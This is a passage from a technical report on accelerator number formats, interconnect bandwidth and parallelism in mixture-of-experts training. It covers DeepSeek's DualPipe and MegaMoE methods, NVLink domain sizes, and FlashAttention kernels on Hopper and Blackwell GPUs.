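Huawei also has its own formats. HiF8, which the Ascend 950 supports, divides its 8 bits differently depending on the size of the number. Numbers near 1 get three fraction bits, as in E4M3, while very large and very small numbers get only one, leaving more bits for the exponent. HiF8 therefore spans 38 powers of two, compared with 18 for E4M3, which reduces the need for a separate scale for every small block. Huawei's 4-bit format, HiF4, groups 64 numbers under 32 bits of shared scales in three levels, for an average of 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. Under Huawei's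 2025 roadmap, HiF4 support begins with the Ascend 960, planned for late 2027.

| Chip | FP8 arithmetic | Block scales in hardware | FP4 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | No | No | No |
| H800, H20, H200 | Yes | No | No |
| B200, GB300 | Yes | MXFP8, MXFP4, NVFP4 | Yes |
| Ascend 910C | No (INT8 only) | No | No |
| Ascend 950 | Yes, including HiF8 | MXFP8, MXFP4 | Yes |

DeepSeek-V4's experts are in MXFP4, so the 950 can use them as published. Huawei's list does not include NVFP4, which matters more for training. A developer pretraining in 4 bits on the 950 would have to use MXFP4, which needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 in Nvidia's comparison. Nvidia has an interest in that result, but Hu's runs also ended with higher loss in MXFP4 than in NVFP4.

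## Links between chips and the ways of splitting a model

Large models are split across many chips, and the faster each chip calculates, the sooner it needs data from the others. Each way of splitting a model puts a different load on the links between chips. Some work well over an ordinary data-centre network, but others are practical only inside a scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest links. An H800's domain is a server with eight GPUs, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks each form a domain of 72. Beyond the domain, data travels over the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a GB300's one-way speed as 900 GB/s over NVLink and 100 GB/s over InfiniBand.

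### What each kind of parallelism sends

In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different examples. To keep the copies identical, the chips exchange and average their gradients at the end of each training step. There are as many gradients as parameters, but the chips send them only once per step. A step usually consists of several micro-batches, small portions of the data that the chips process one after another, and a longer step reduces the amount of communication per token.

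Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured this effect with a 19-billion-parameter model on eight B300s. When they raised tokens per step from about 131,000 to 4.2 million, MFU rose from 25.2% to 41.4%. They also tested a variant that saves memory by keeping only a slice of the model on each chip and fetching the rest for every micro-batch. Its MFU rose only from 26.4% to 29.8%, because it has to keep fetching however long the step is.

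Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a consecutive group of layers, called a stage. For every micro-batch, a stage sends one vector per token to the next stage and later receives the gradient of that vector, so chips exchange little data. The drawback is idle time, known as the pipeline bubble, because late stages have no work at the start of a step and early stages have none at certain points near its end.

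Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip computes part of a layer's result, and the chips then add their parts together, usually twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each time, the next calculation cannot start until the exchange finishes.

In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts. At every MoE layer, the router chooses experts for each token, and the token's vector goes to the chips that hold those experts in a transfer called the dispatch. A second transfer, the combine, brings the results back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and the amount depends on the text.

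The table gives rough estimates of the traffic for a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dimensions: 1.6 trillion parameters, 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, six routed experts per token and 94.4 million tokens per step. The estimates use two bytes per number, except in vectors sent to the experts, where each number takes one byte. V4-Pro passes four vectors per token from layer to layer instead of one, so its real pipeline traffic would be about four times the figure shown.

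| Parallelism | What the chips send | How often | Traffic per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 8 copies | Gradients of all parameters | Once per step | 0.5 MB |
| Pipeline, 16 stages | One vector per token and its gradient | At each stage boundary, for every micro-batch | 0.4 MB |
| Expert | Each token to six experts and back | At each MoE layer, forward and backward | 16 MB |
| Tensor, 8 chips | Partial results of each layer | Four times per layer | 49 MB |

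Data and pipeline parallelism can therefore use the slower network, while tensor and expert parallelism compete for the fast links. Tao and colleagues used the fast links for expert parallelism. They left out tensor parallelism because each expert fitted on one GPU, and they put each group of eight expert-parallel GPUs in one server. Pipeline and gradient traffic between servers went over InfiniBand. In a throughput test with random routing, this arrangement ran a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 B300s at 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, or 38% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Fast-link domains of eight chips can thus be enough to train a very large model, if all of each layer's experts fit on eight chips.

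### DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek split V3 into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. It also used data parallelism, dividing the optimizer's working data among the copies of the model. Because the experts were on different servers, their traffic had to cross InfiniBand as well as the H800's weakened NVLink.

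An H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is usable, according to Zhao and colleagues. To compensate for the reduced NVLink bandwidth, DeepSeek gave each GPU its own 50 GB/s InfiniBand card, which carries about 40 GB/s in practice. NVLink was still about four times as fast as InfiniBand.

DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism in training because it would have been inefficient over the reduced NVLink bandwidth. V3 has as many layers as V4-Pro and vectors of the same size, so splitting every layer over eight chips would have added about 49 MB of traffic per token. At 160 GB/s, that is about 306 microseconds of link time, compared with about 680 microseconds of chip time per token for the whole training run. An H100 that reached the same share of its rated NVLink speed would need 136 microseconds. DeepSeek could avoid tensor parallelism because it had reduced memory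 use in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. It still uses tensor parallelism selectively when serving users, to shorten response times.

#### Confining each token to four servers

V3 has 256 routed experts per MoE layer and uses eight of them for each token. DeepSeek placed 32 experts on each of the eight servers. Without further measures, a token might cross InfiniBand eight times in each direction.

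DeepSeek reduced this traffic in two ways. A token that needs several experts on the same server crosses InfiniBand only once. It goes to the GPU in the same position as the one that sent it, and that GPU forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs with the right experts. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers. The router scores each server by adding up the token's highest expert scores there, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the token's eight experts from those.

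The number of InfiniBand transfers thus falls from as many as eight to at most four. The limit itself saves less on average. If routing were random, eight experts would be on an average of about 5.3 different servers, so a cap of four removes about a quarter of the transfers that remain after the chips stop sending duplicates.

The forwarding also suits the H800's ratio of NVLink to InfiniBand speed. In the time InfiniBand delivers one token to a server, NVLink can pass on 3.2 copies. Across four servers, that allows about 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2) in the same communication time, although V3 uses only eight.

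This arrangement changes the model as well as the software, since a token may go to a lower-scoring expert if a better one is in a fifth server. DeepSeek removed the limit in V4 and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, redesigned its parallelism to keep training efficient.

DeepSeek published the programs that run these transfers as DeepEP, the library that produced PyTorch's 32% gain on B200s. When training V3, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each GPU's processor cores solely for these transfers. DeepEP sends tokens to the experts in FP8, which halves that part of the traffic compared with BF16. It returns the results in BF16 because they need more accuracy.

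#### DualPipe

Even with these savings, communication between servers took about as long as the arithmetic. If the GPUs had alternated between the two, they would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek addressed this with DualPipe, a pipeline schedule that gives each GPU two unrelated pieces of work at once.

DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch through the GPU's layers with the backward pass of another. It divides each pass into attention, dispatch, expert arithmetic and combine, so that the GPU can compute for one micro-batch while the other's tokens are in transit. In the backward pass, the previous stage needs only the gradient of the inputs, so the GPU can leave the gradient of the weights until it would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek reports that the schedule completely hid both the expert traffic and the pipeline traffic behind computation.

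DualPipe also shortens the pipeline bubble. In the formulas below, P is the number of stages, F the time for a forward pass through one stage, B the time for a full backward pass, and W the part of B that computes weight gradients. F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass run together. The example uses 16 stages with F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3, which assumes that running the two passes together saves no time.

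| Schedule | Idle time per step | Example | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, the usual schedule | (P − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 1 |
| ZB1P, an earlier low-bubble schedule | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 2 |

With 64 micro-batches, each stage has 192 units of useful work, so DualPipe cuts the idle share from 19% under the usual schedule to 7%. ZB1P does almost as well in this example. DualPipe's main advantage is therefore that it hides communication, which makes F&B shorter than F plus B.

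DualPipe feeds micro-batches into both ends of the pipeline, so each GPU must hold both an early and a late stage, and the cluster holds two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek considered the extra memory use small because it had spread the experts over so many GPUs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a later "cut-in-half" procedure that removes the two-way feeding and the need for a second copy.

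DeepSeek used the same idea to serve V3 on H800s, with two micro-batches taking turns to calculate and communicate. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes groups of 32 GPUs for reading prompts and groups of 144 GPUs, in 18 servers, for writing answers. InfiniBand can thus support very wide expert parallelism, with a loss of speed that depends on the balance between arithmetic and traffic.

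### When arithmetic can hide communication

DeepSeek-V4 came with a simple condition for that balance. Let C be a chip's peak arithmetic speed in operations per second, and B its bandwidth to other chips in bytes per second. (This B has nothing to do with the backward pass above.) A piece of work needs V_comp operations and sends V_comm bytes. The arithmetic takes V_comp / C seconds and the communication takes V_comm / B seconds. If the two run at the same time, communication adds nothing as long as it takes no longer than the arithmetic:

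V_comm / B ≤ V_comp / C, which rearranges to C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

In an MoE layer, the piece of work is one token's visit to one expert. Let h be the length of the token's vector, 7,168 in V4-Pro, and d the internal width of an expert, 3,072. An expert contains three matrices with h × d entries each. Two of them turn the vector of h numbers into vectors of d numbers, and the third turns the result back into h numbers. At two operations per entry, the visit takes 3 × 2 × h × d = 6hd operations. The vector travels to the expert in FP8, which takes h bytes, and the result returns in BF16, which takes 2h bytes. That makes 3h bytes in total, and therefore

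C / B ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

For V4-Pro, one visit takes 132 million operations and moves 21,504 bytes. The vector length h cancels out of the ratio of operations to bytes, so the ratio depends only on the width of the experts. V4-Flash has experts 2,048 wide, which lowers the limit to 4,096 operations per byte and raises the bandwidth a chip needs by half. Many narrow experts therefore need more link bandwidth than a few wide ones.

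B has to be the bandwidth in one direction, because the links carry both directions at once. When the load is even, each chip sends 3h bytes per visit, made up of its own tokens and the results it returns for other chips' tokens, and receives the same amount. The table therefore uses half of the two-way totals on data sheets.

| Chip and arithmetic | C, trillion operations/s | B, GB/s one way | C / B | Bandwidth needed for V4-Pro, GB/s | Within the limit of 6,144? |
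|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 450 | 4,398 | 322 | Yes |
| H800, FP8 | 1,979 | 200 | 9,895 | 322 | No |
| H20, FP8 | 296 | 450 | 658 | 48 | Yes |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 900 | 5,000 | 732 | Yes |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 1,465 | No |
| GB300, FP8 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,556 | 814 | Yes |
| GB300, FP4 | 15,000 | 900 | 16,667 | 2,441 | No |

The H800's slower NVLink is enough to put it over the limit. On Blackwell, links that are fast enough for FP8 are too slow for FP4, because the arithmetic finishes in half the time or less while sending the tokens takes as long as before. Sending the tokens to the experts in 4 bits cuts the traffic from 3h to about 2.5h bytes and raises the limit to 7,373, which is still well below the ratios for FP4. V4's mixed FP4 and FP8 arithmetic runs at the FP8 rate, so the FP8 rows apply to it.

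An H20 cluster loses little time to communication, but only because each chip calculates so slowly that its links are far faster than it needs. Even a 50 GB/s InfiniBand card like those in DeepSeek's cluster would give the H20 a ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth of 5,920, just inside the limit. The same card gives an H800 a ratio of 39,580.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition compares peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. If the expert arithmetic runs at half its peak, the H800's ratio over NVLink falls to 4,948, within the limit. If NVLink also delivers only 160 of its 200 GB/s, the ratio is 6,184, just over it. The H800 is therefore borderline for V4-Pro's experts within a server. The condition also ignores attention and the backward pass, whose arithmetic can hide more of the traffic.

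Other omissions make communication harder to hide. Sul and colleagues, who work at Stanford and the coding company Cursor, use a fuller account of the time an MoE layer takes:

layer time = the longest of (arithmetic, memory access, communication) + parts that cannot overlap + synchronisation + delays from the host processor

DeepSeek's condition compares only arithmetic and communication. It leaves out memory access, which matters most when a model writes answers, and the steps that cannot overlap, such as the first dispatch, before any expert has work, and the last combine, when no work remains. It also omits synchronisation, the time chips spend signalling to each other that data has arrived. In tests with 4 to 64 GPUs, Sul and colleagues found that these signals took 8% to 18% of the dispatch time when the sending chip pushed tokens to the receiver. When the receiving chip fetched the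 tokens itself, the signals took 4 microseconds or less. DeepSeek-V4's software also has the receiving chip fetch the tokens, to reduce signalling time.

Communication can also slow the arithmetic running alongside it, because both use the chip's memory, cache and processor cores. In a test on two servers with experts spread over 16 GPUs, Tao and colleagues found that simultaneous transfers slowed the experts' arithmetic by 23% to 27%. They warn that overlapping the two can lose more time than it saves. DeepSeek adds that a program which keeps arithmetic, memory and links busy at the same time can reach the chip's power limit, which makes the chip slow down.

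Finally, the formula assumes an even load. If many tokens choose the same expert, the chip that holds it receives more than its share, and the other chips have to wait for it.

### MegaMoE and its waves

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the separate programs for an MoE layer with a single one, MegaMoE. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* lists MegaMoE's parts as dispatch, the first expert multiplication, the activation function, the second multiplication and combine. On Blackwell, the program moves tokens over NVLink while the matrix units calculate.

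Earlier systems also overlapped some of these steps. Comet, for example, ran the dispatch alongside the first multiplication and the combine alongside the second, but all the experts had to wait for one another between the two multiplications. MegaMoE divides the experts into small groups, or waves, and starts calculating for a wave as soon as its tokens have arrived. In the steady state, the chip calculates for one wave while it receives tokens for the next and returns results from the previous one.

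Suppose the dispatch takes 1 unit of time, the expert arithmetic 4 and the combine 2. Run one after another, they take 7 units. With four equal waves, only the first quarter of the dispatch and the last quarter of the combine don't overlap with the arithmetic, so the layer takes 0.25 + 4 + 0.5 = 4.75 units and runs 1.47 times as fast. With 16 waves, it takes about 4.2 units and runs 1.67 times as fast. Because the arithmetic alone takes 4 units, the layer can't run more than 1.75 times as fast, however many waves are used.

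Very small waves are inefficient because they leave the matrix units partly unused. Sul and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs with their own fused program, which similarly processes tokens in portions. The best portion size ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens depending on the model and the load, and it gave 1.38 to 3.53 times the throughput of the worst.

DeepSeek tested its scheme on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. It ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as well-tuned separate programs in general serving, and up to 1.96 times as fast where short delays matter most, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also calculated a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 for V4-Flash. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) point out in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that this implies a simple version of the MoE layer spends almost half its time on communication. The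 measured figures are so close to the theoretical one that they probably describe the MoE layers alone. A whole model would gain less, because the scheme does not speed up attention and the other parts.

MegaMoE only runs the model forwards. Sul and colleagues built a fused program that also handles the backward pass, for the 72-GPU domain. On single MoE layers, they compared it with the fastest public alternative for each case:

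| Arithmetic | Largest speed-up, forward | Largest speed-up, backward |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| MXFP8 | 2.37 | 1.78 |

The pattern fits DeepSeek's condition. MXFP8 arithmetic is faster, so communication takes up more of the total time and hiding it saves more. The backward pass has more arithmetic, so it gains less. In Cursor's training system, on 512 GB300s, the program raised throughput by 41% over a version based on DeepEP, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU.

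DeepSeek concludes from its own measurements that chip designers should aim for a balance between arithmetic and bandwidth. Each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek expects bandwidth beyond that ratio to bring diminishing returns and would rather see the chip area used for something else.

### Why a domain of 72 chips still helps

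Serving tests seem to suggest the opposite. Shan and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, tracked V4-Pro's speed on different systems for six weeks after its release. By 6 June 2026, the 72-GPU GB300 rack was ahead of every other system they compared under SGLang. With multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens at a time, the rack led at every response speed they examined. They put its cost at $0.156 per million output tokens for users receiving 50 tokens per second. They attribute the lead to the size of the rack's NVLink domain, which keeps wide expert parallelism on NVLink, while eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers have to use InfiniBand much sooner.

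Both findings can be true because DeepSeek's argument is about the bandwidth of each chip, while the rack's advantage comes from the number of chips with that bandwidth. With more chips, each one can hold fewer experts and so read fewer weights from memory for every token it writes.

An idealised example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each GPU generates answers for 128 users at once, one token at a time for each user. V4-Pro sends each token to six of its 384 routed experts, and each expert's weights take up about 35 megabytes in MXFP4. The table gives the time per layer on Blackwell chips at their full rated speeds, which are 8 TB/s for memory, 900 GB/s for NVLink and 100 GB/s for InfiniBand.

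| | 8 GPUs, one server | 64 GPUs, one NVLink domain | 64 GPUs, eight servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Tokens per expert | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| Reading expert weights | 211 µs | 26 µs | 26 µs |
| Expert arithmetic in FP8 | 23 µs | 23 µs | 23 µs |
| Communication | 16 µs | 18 µs | 144 µs |

If everything overlaps perfectly, the slowest item sets the time. A single server needs 211 microseconds because its GPUs read 48 experts to do the same amount of arithmetic. The large NVLink domain needs 26 microseconds. Eight separate servers read as few weights as the NVLink domain, but their network transfers take 144 microseconds. Sending each token only once per server, as DeepEP does, would cut that by about a quarter.

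Doubling NVLink's speed would not improve the results in the middle column, because communication already takes less time than reading the weights. This is DeepSeek's point about diminishing returns. InfiniBand is far too slow to meet DeepSeek's threshold. At 100 GB/s, a B200 can perform 45,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, more than seven times the threshold.

The eightfold difference between the first two columns is an upper bound, because real systems also spend time on attention and on reading each user's stored context, and spreading out the experts reduces neither. The comparisons by Shan and colleagues do not isolate the effect of the domain. Their GB300 results improved through several changes at once, including 4-bit activations, more GPUs for reading prompts, and wider expert groups, which grew from 8 to 16 GPUs and so occupied only part of the rack. The best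 width depends on the load, and on B300 servers part of an early threefold improvement came from narrowing the groups from eight GPUs to four.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its own model, gives a cleaner measurement because the chips and the model stayed the same. The software had been placing expert groups without regard to rack boundaries, so some of their traffic went over InfiniBand. When Nvidia kept each group within one GB200 rack, total throughput rose by 20%. This result comes from one reinforcement-learning system whose groups had been only partly misplaced, so it does not show how much throughput a cluster of eight-GPU servers would lose.

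Large domains also let a single user receive text faster. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on V3's speed by assuming that only communication takes time. Each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token travels to nine experts, including one that all tokens share, and back. Over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, one layer's communication takes 121 microseconds. Two micro-batches take turns, and the model has 61 layers, so a token takes 2 × 61 × 121 microseconds, or 14.8 milliseconds, which gives 67 tokens per second. At 900 GB/s, as in a GB200 rack, a token takes 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. No real system reaches these figures, but better overlapping cannot raise the InfiniBand limit, because the calculation already counts only communication time. A developer without a large domain can respond by sending fewer bytes or having the model draft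 several tokens at once.

Software does not automatically benefit from a large domain. Sul and colleagues found that, on the 72-GPU rack, a plain program built from standard PyTorch and Nvidia components beat every specialised alternative in nearly half of the configurations tested. Most of the alternatives targeted smaller domains linked by InfiniBand. The rack's host processors also took 1.46 to 2.97 times as long to launch common operations as those of an eight-GPU B300 system, so software that often waits for the host loses more time on the rack.

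DeepSeek's tests on Ascend suggest that the gains from overlapping methods such as DualPipe and MegaMoE largely carry over to other chips. These methods can hide communication only for as long as the arithmetic takes, and that time shrinks as chips get faster. Sul and colleagues note that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, has 3.5 times the GB300's FP8 speed but only 1.67 times its link bandwidth. Its ratio of FP8 arithmetic to link bandwidth would be about 11,600 operations per byte, nearly twice the limit for V4-Pro and higher than the H800's.

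## Kernels written for one chip

MegaMoE and DeepSeek's FP8 multiplication program are both kernels, programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. A kernel's author decides which data the chip keeps next to its arithmetic units and when it fetches the rest. The best choices depend on the size and speed of each part of the chip, so a kernel tuned for one chip can run slowly on another or fail to run.

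### Tiles and levels of memory

An Nvidia GPU divides its work among streaming multiprocessors (SMs), processor cores that each have their own Tensor Cores, registers and shared memory. The H100 has 132 SMs. The figures below come from Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues' *FlashAttention-3* (2024).

| Memory on the H100 | Available to | Capacity | Bandwidth, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | One thread each | 256 KB per SM | Not given |
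| Shared memory | A group of threads on one SM | 228 KB per SM | 31 TB/s |
| L2 cache | All SMs | 50 MB | 12 TB/s |
| Main memory | All SMs | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |

When the chip multiplies two large BF16 matrices, it computes each number in the result from a row of one matrix and a column of the other. If it fetched both from main memory for every number, it would do half an operation per byte fetched. It must do 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so it would run at about 0.2% of that speed.

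A good kernel gives each SM a tile of the result, say 128 rows by 256 columns, and copies the matching pieces of both matrices into shared memory. At each step along the rows and columns, the SM fetches 128 + 256 numbers, or 768 bytes, and does 2 × 128 × 256 = 65,536 operations with them, which is 85 operations per byte. The H100 needs 82 operations per byte to run at full speed from its L2 cache, so this tile is just large enough. A 128 × 128 tile would give only 64. A 256 × 256 tile would give 128, but its running totals, at four bytes each, would fill all of the SM's registers.

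On a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same cache, the 128 × 256 tile would be too small, and the programmer would have to find room for a larger one or let neighbouring SMs share the data they fetch.

Two other main ways to save time are to fetch the next tile while the Tensor Cores multiply the current one, and to fuse several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never travel to main memory and back.

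### From PyTorch to machine code

Programmers can write GPU code at several levels of abstraction. Lower levels give more control over the chip, but the code usually runs on fewer chips.

| Layer | What the programmer specifies | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Whole operations, for which the library picks ready-made kernels | Any accelerator with a set of kernels |
| Triton, TileLang | Operations on tiles, which a compiler turns into work for threads | Chips that the compiler supports |
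| CUDA C++ | What each thread does and what goes into shared memory | Nvidia GPUs |
| PTX | Single instructions for an idealised Nvidia GPU | Nvidia GPUs that support those instructions |
| Machine code | Single instructions for a real GPU | Usually one generation |

Most people never write PTX, but their programs pass through it. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that the company's compiler turns CUDA C++ into PTX, and a second program turns the PTX into machine code. Triton's compiler also produces PTX. If a developer ships the PTX inside an application, Nvidia's driver can translate it for the GPU in the user's machine. An application compiled in 2018 can therefore run on a Blackwell chip. PTX that uses newer instructions won't run on an older GPU that lacks them.

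Hopper introduced an exception to this forward compatibility. Nvidia guarantees a small set of Hopper's features, most of them for the Tensor Cores, only on that architecture. Code that uses them does not run on any later GPU, even if the developer ships it as PTX. The fastest Hopper kernels depend on these features.

Nvidia advises most developers against writing PTX by hand, but considers it worthwhile for an inner loop that runs billions of times. Each such change may add very little speed. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) describes two PTX "fence" instructions that make the chip wait until its data has arrived. They slow a Blackwell matrix kernel by 20 to 30 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of a B200's 8-bit peak.

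### FlashAttention-3 on Hopper

FlashAttention, a family of kernels for the attention layers of language models, shows how much of a kernel has to change with the chip. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The chip compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

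scores = query × keys, weights = softmax(scores), output = weights × values

With 16,384 tokens, one attention head (one of many copies of this calculation that run side by side) produces 268 million scores, which take up 537 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Standard software writes them all to main memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, first published in 2022, computes them tile by tile and never stores the full matrix.

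Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on every score in its row. To avoid overflow, the kernel subtracts the row's largest score before taking exponentials, but it starts before reading the whole row. It therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum. When a tile contains a score above the running maximum, the kernel scales down everything it has added up so far.

FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of the H100's peak, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80% to 85%. This was partly because FlashAttention-2 used Tensor Core instructions from Ampere, the generation before the H100's. Shah and colleagues rewrote it around several features of the newer chip.

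Hopper has a Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that copies tiles from main memory to shared memory by itself. PyTorch's *Accelerating MoEs with a Triton Persistent Cache-Aware Grouped GEMM Kernel* notes that this frees registers and ordinary cores for other work. Hopper's Tensor Cores can also run asynchronously, so a group of threads can start a multiplication and do other work while it runs. Version 3 assigns some threads only to copying and others only to calculating. It also moves registers from the copying threads, which need few, to the calculating threads.

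The freed time goes to softmax. With heads 128 numbers wide, each score takes 512 operations of matrix arithmetic and one exponential. A separate unit computes exponentials at 1/256 of the Tensor Cores' speed, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix arithmetic. If the chip did the two in sequence, the Tensor Cores would be idle for a third of the time. Version 3 alternates two groups of threads so that one computes exponentials while the other multiplies. It also overlaps the two kinds of work within each group.

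The table gives forward-pass speeds on an H100 in BF16, for 8,192 tokens and heads 128 wide, without the mask that hides later tokens.

| Kernel | Trillion operations/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 139 | 14% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 358 | 36% |
| FlashAttention-2's method in Triton | 449 | 45% |
| cuDNN, Nvidia's own library | 678 | 69% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 750 | 76% |

The Triton version ran faster than the hand-written version 2, which experts had tuned for the older chip, because Triton's compiler used Hopper's instructions. Version 3's lead over cuDNN was much smaller than its lead over version 2, and at 512 tokens cuDNN was faster.

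Version 3 reached at best about 840 trillion operations per second, or 85% of the chip's peak, with attention heads 256 wide. The often-quoted figure of 75% comes from the July 2024 preprint of *FlashAttention-3*. In another test, the full kernel ran at 661 trillion operations per second. It ran at 582 trillion without the overlap inside each group, and at 570 trillion without separate copying threads.

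In FP8, version 3 reached 1,300 trillion operations per second, only about two-thirds of the FP8 peak. The shorter format doubles the speed of the matrix arithmetic but does not speed up the exponentials.

The H800 and H20 are Hopper chips and can use version 3. The A800 is an Ampere chip without the copying unit or the asynchronous Tensor Core instructions, so its owners have to stay with version 2, which suits the A800 better than Hopper chips.

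### FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell

Blackwell does not support Hopper's Tensor Core instructions, so version 3 could not run on the new chips without changes. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) also reports that each SM on a B200 does 8,192 BF16 operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on Hopper, while the rates for exponentials (16 per cycle) and shared memory reads (128 bytes per cycle) have not changed.

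Their method of counting cycles shows how this affects the forward pass. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with heads 128 wide, the two matrix multiplications together take 4 × 128³ operations, and softmax takes 128² exponentials. The table applies the method to several chips and formats.

| Chip and format | Cycles for matrix arithmetic | Cycles for exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
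| H100, FP8 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B200, BF16 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B200, FP4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| B300, BF16 | 1,024 | 512 |

On the B200, exponentials take as long as the matrix arithmetic even in BF16, so Zadouri and colleagues compute some of them on the ordinary multiply-and-add units. They split the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For example, 2^−3.4 becomes 2^−4 × 2^0.6. Computing 2^−4 only requires writing −4 into the exponent bits of a floating-point number, and a cubic polynomial approximates 2^0.6.

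The polynomial's largest relative error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit. However, the kernel rounds the result to BF16, and the rounding error is more than 40 times larger than the polynomial's, so the final accuracy is practically the same. The extra calculations take up registers, so the kernel computes only 10% to 25% of the exponentials with the polynomial. At 25%, the hardware unit's time would fall from 1,024 cycles to 768.

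Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling in softmax. It rescales earlier results only if the running maximum has risen enough to change them by a factor of more than 256. Otherwise it keeps subtracting the old maximum, which is safe because the numbers stay well within range. The final division by the row's sum gives the right answer either way.

Blackwell's Tensor Cores write their results to a new 256 KB "tensor memory" in each SM, rather than to registers as Hopper's do. That leaves room for tiles twice as large and for more multiplications at once, so the researchers also had to redesign the order of the work and how it was divided among threads. A separate group of threads now does the rescaling while the others continue with softmax.

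Training also needs the backward pass, which has five multiplications per tile instead of two. Its bottleneck is shared memory, which takes 3,328 cycles against 2,560 for the matrix arithmetic. Blackwell lets two SMs cooperate on one multiplication, with each loading only half of one input. Zadouri and colleagues used this feature to cut shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% more than the arithmetic takes.

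Version 4 reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. It ran up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN 9.13 and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version. Its best speed is 1.9 times version 3's best on the H100, although the B200's peak speed is 2.3 times the H100's.

Some of these techniques also work on older chips. When tiles differ in length, as they do when each token can attend only to earlier ones, version 4 starts the longest first so that the SMs finish at about the same time. On an H200, this ordering raised speed by 4% to 14%, depending on the type of attention.

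#### Differences within the Blackwell generation

The B300 can compute 32 exponentials per cycle in each SM, twice the B200's rate, according to the documentation for Yandex's *FLAMIA* (2026), a set of 8-bit and 4-bit attention kernels that runs on both chips. In BF16, computing exponentials with a polynomial should therefore help much less on the B300 than on the B200.

Computing exponentials takes up most of the running time when attention runs in FP4. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reaches at most 2.13 times the BF16 forward speed on Blackwell, although FP4 multiplication is four times as fast. A shortage of usable tensor memory was the main obstacle to overlapping more of that kernel's work.

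Blackwell gaming cards are a poor substitute for Blackwell data-centre chips in developing such kernels. *MpFA* (2026) explains that the RTX 5090 has Tensor Cores that handle low-bit formats but lacks the data-centre chips' tensor memory and the instructions that use it. Kernels designed for the card cannot fully use a B200, so a developer would have to rewrite much of the fast attention code written for gaming cards to move it to the larger chips.

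Even experts leave some speed unused at first. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that, six months after version 4 appeared, beat it by an average of 7.3% over 24 BF16 test cases on a B200. The kernel subtracts a fixed number in softmax instead of a running maximum, which removes the rescaling in the unmasked case. When later tokens were masked, its forward pass was 1.5% slower than version 4's. The kernel is written in an extension of Triton, the language in which the earlier version had been much slower.

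### What DeepSeek wrote in PTX

DeepSeek's best-known PTX code moves tokens between experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes reserving 20 of each H800's 132 SMs for this and dividing them into ten communication channels. Separate groups of threads send, forward and receive the tokens going out to the experts. As the experts' results return, the threads also add them up. The software adjusts the number of threads on each task to the traffic.

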